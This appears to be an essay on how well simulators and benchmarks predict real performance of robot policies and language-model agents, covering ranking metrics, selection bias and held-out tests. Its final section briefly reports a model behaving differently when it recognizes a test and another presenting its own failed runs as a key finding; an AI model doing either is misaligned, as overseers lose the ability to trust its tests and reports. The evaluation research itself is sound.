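Researchers commonly use three measures to compare simulated and real success rates. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line. The Spearman rank correlation applies the same calculation to the policies' ranks, so it is 1 when both orders are identical. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, researchers find the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly places above or below it. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies.

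Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 80%, 75% and 40% of real trials:

| Mistake in the simulated ranking | Spearman correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| A and B swap places | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| B and C swap places | 0.5 | 0.23 |

The second mistake matters more because B is much better than C, and only the MMRV reflects this. None of the three measures shows whether the simulated success rates are accurate. A simulator that understated every rate by 20 percentage points would still get a perfect result on all of them.

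### How well simulators rank robot policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers ran them on a real robot and in three physics-based simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM. They varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instructions and the objects.

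| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after brief training of the policies in it | 0.875 | 0.015 |

The results behind these averages vary widely. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the instructions changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the scene's appearance changed. A higher correlation also doesn't always lead to a better choice. VLA-Arena and REALM put the same policy first in all four settings, and that policy performed best in the real world in three of them.

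The last row of the table may be too favourable. The researchers chose REALM because it agreed best with the real results, and ten training demonstrations per task gave better agreement than five or twenty. They then reported how well this combination agreed with those same results. Choosing a simulator can therefore also produce an optimizer's curse.

Many newer simulators are learned world models, neural networks that generate video of what the robot's cameras would see after each action. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) checks one against more than 1,600 real trials. The model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy but predicted success rates that were too low. For the best version, it predicted which changes to the scene would hurt performance most, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06.

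*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports even closer agreement for six policies, with a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. However, that model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the test did not show how a policy would react to the model's mistakes.

Other world models make tasks too easy. The model in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) slightly overstated success rates, and both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also overstated them. A model that overstated every policy's success by the same amount would still rank the policies correctly. Errors that differ between policies are more dangerous, as two studies that used a conventional simulator as the ground truth illustrate.

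In *PrimeSim* (2026), researchers tested an existing world model on eight policies and found a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Yet it understated the success of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points:

| Success in the conventional simulator | Success in the world model |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best policy came last of the three. Choosing the second-best would lose only 3 points, but a developer who wanted the best would have picked the wrong policy. The new model in the same paper ranked all eight correctly.

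The existing models in *DreamTrue* (2026) had a different fault, sometimes generating video of a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. By the paper's fitted line, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one at 90% would appear to succeed 91% of the time. A policy trained in such a model could exploit this fault by earning rewards for failed grasps. The paper's new model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

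Technical settings can also change how policies rank. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some models reversed the real order of two policies when they generated each video in fewer steps.

Most of these correlations are based on three to eight policies, so they are imprecise. With five policies and a Pearson correlation of 0.7, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.98. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) reports a direct comparison with reality for only one task and three policies, because recreating the benchmark's scenes accurately is difficult.

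High correlations are also easier to achieve when the policies differ greatly. If real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, the correlation is 0.95. For policies whose real rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same errors reduce the correlation to 0.6. The eight policies in *PrimeSim* ranged from 29% to 85% success, but developers often have to choose between much closer candidates.

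### Language models on benchmarks and real work

Developers of language-model agents also use simulated tasks, sometimes with a second model playing the user. For example, a simulated customer who always gave the right order number would hide an agent's failure to check it. Benchmarks made of fixed tasks can miss similar failures.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied in November 2026. Epoch also gave the models tasks its employees do and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, and that neither met the standard on any task. The index therefore gave little basis for choosing between them,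 and choosing at random would give an average score 8.5 points lower than choosing Fable.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a different result from an earlier round, in which the previous models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), that round used 11 tasks, so a few results could move the average by several points.

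An overall score can also hide differences between kinds of work. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

Epoch's tasks are also only a sample of real work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. The 17-point difference shows which model did better on Epoch's tasks, but a law firm might need the other model.

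A score of 65% also doesn't mean that the model finished 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would reject or revise all of these results if an employee had submitted them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures acceptable work more directly, by having people compare an agent's freelance projects with those of a paid professional. Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's in 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

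### The best of 50 policies

Suppose a developer compares 50 policies whose simulated and real scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.7. If both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest simulated score will be 2.25 on average. The policy with that score has an expected real score of 0.7 × 2.25, or about 1.57.

Suppose the policies' success rates average 50% both in simulation and in reality, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The policy that scores best in simulation will succeed about 72% of the time there and 66% in reality. It is still a good choice, because in reality a random policy would succeed 50% of the time and the best one about 72%.

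A particular winner may be better or worse than 66%. Among policies with the same simulated score, real success rates vary with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. A held-out test of 100 real trials, with a standard error of about 5 points, can narrow this range. If the winner succeeds in 60 of the 100 trials, the developer should combine the two pieces of evidence:

weight on the test = 7.1² / (7.1² + 5²) = 0.67

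estimate = 66% + 0.67 × (60% − 66%) = 62%

The developer could also use real trials to choose the policy, by running 100 with each of the top ten from the simulator and keeping the one with the best result. Approximate averages for the two approaches are:

| Choice | Result that decided the choice | Real success rate | Average result of a new real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 in simulation | 72% | 66% | 66% |
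| Best real result among the top ten | 74% | 70% | 70% |

The second approach finds a better policy, but the test used to choose it overstates its success by about 4 points, so an unbiased estimate requires new trials.

Reusing a test can do more damage if the developer keeps adjusting one policy and repeats the 100 trials after each change. Even if none of the changes has any effect, the best of ten results will be about 7.7 points too high. That error is larger than the gap of almost 7 points between simulation and reality that the test was supposed to reveal.

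### Six checks from the building record

Recording how many candidates a developer tried takes almost no effort. In the example, the winner's simulated score is 3.5 points too high with 5 candidates, 6.7 with 50 and 9.1 with 500. Without this count, nobody can calculate the correction, which is one reason we can learn so little about selection from data on finished buildings. The record should include discarded versions. However, versions saved from one training run probably share many errors, so 500 of them may inflate the winning score less than 500 independent policies would.

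To shrink the winning score, the developer needs real results from earlier policies to estimate the correlation and the average real score. Without those results, the amount of shrinkage is a guess. The correction can also raise the score. If the 50 policies averaged 30% in the simulator but 50% in reality, the winner's 52% in simulation would imply about 66% in reality. A developer using DeepMind's world model might need an upward correction, because the model's success rates were too low.

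Developers should also test where the simulator is weakest. If its errors are concentrated in 5% of situations, only about five of 100 randomly chosen trials will cover those situations. Judging from the robot studies, likely weak points include failed grasps, unfamiliar scenes and worn parts. Benchmarks need similar scrutiny. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four.

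Reserving a real-world test that isn't used to select the system has the clearest justification, but such tests take a lot of human time. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that resets a real robot's workspace and detects success automatically, which cut the human time needed by more than 99%. The study also tested an easier substitute, measuring how closely a policy's actions match recordings held back from training, but this measure was negatively correlated with real performance. A held-out test therefore has to measure the outcome the developer wants as well as use new data. For language models, it also needs new tasks because, as Hong and colleagues note, developers sometimes train models to a benchmark, much as a school might teach to an exam.

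A study of household robot tasks shows why evaluations need to measure the whole outcome. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that trained policies broke a safety rule, for example by knocking over an object, in 6 to 21% of the runs in which they completed the task. Two policies had almost the same success rate, about 32%, but their safety violation rates differed by six percentage points.

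Measuring safety alone would also be misleading. Policies without task-specific training broke no rule in 78 to 83% of runs but completed fewer than 2% of tasks, and in many of the safe runs they never touched the objects they were supposed to move. Peng and colleagues therefore count the runs that were both successful and safe. A controller trial that reports energy savings without the indoor temperature is misleading in the same way. For office work, the full outcome includes the time people spend checking and correcting the agent's results.

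Monitoring after deployment is necessary because real conditions change. Gears wear out, and Rhode Island's retrofit programme saved less gas per home in later years than in earlier ones. The robot studies stop before deployment, so they do not test how well monitoring works. Monitoring should be easy at Epoch, which now partly automates making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. A bad chart is easy to notice if someone looks at it before publication, but many other AI outputs are used without anyone checking them.

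### Where the comparison with buildings fails

These checks work best for average performance, but the main danger from an AI system may be a rare, catastrophic error. If a developer runs 300 real trials without an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a system used 10,000 times a day would cause about 100 accidents a day. A building's energy meter, by contrast, records total use over the year, so small errors add up and a moderate shortfall becomes visible.

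Simulation may not predict how often such errors happen. Peng and colleagues tested three policies in a total of 12 combinations of policy and test conditions, running each combination 30 times in the simulator and 30 times on the robot. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but 0.09 for safety violations. Part of the disagreement could be noise, since a violation rate of 20% measured in 30 runs has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The real and simulated scenes also matched only approximately, and an operator judged the real violations.

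Still, the same kinds of unsafe behaviour occurred in both. DeepMind's researchers also added hazards to simulated scenes and reproduced some of the resulting unsafe behaviour on real robots. Simulation therefore seems more useful for finding possible accidents than for estimating their frequency.

Another difference is that a language model may respond to signs that it is being graded, while a wall conducts heat at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it. Højmark and colleagues found such a response in o3, although they did not compare testing with ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, a held-out test may not reveal the difference, because the model may recognize that test too. Making tests resemble ordinary use and monitoring the deployed model would both help.

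Some outcomes also have no equivalent of an energy meter. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with too low a limit on output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A check for completeness alone would have accepted the report. AI graders would not necessarily solve the problem, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

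Other effects may take years to appear. For example, people who rely on an AI adviser may become worse at making decisions themselves. Until someone can measure such an effect, developers have no real score to compare with the simulated one, so they cannot tell how much to shrink the simulated score.
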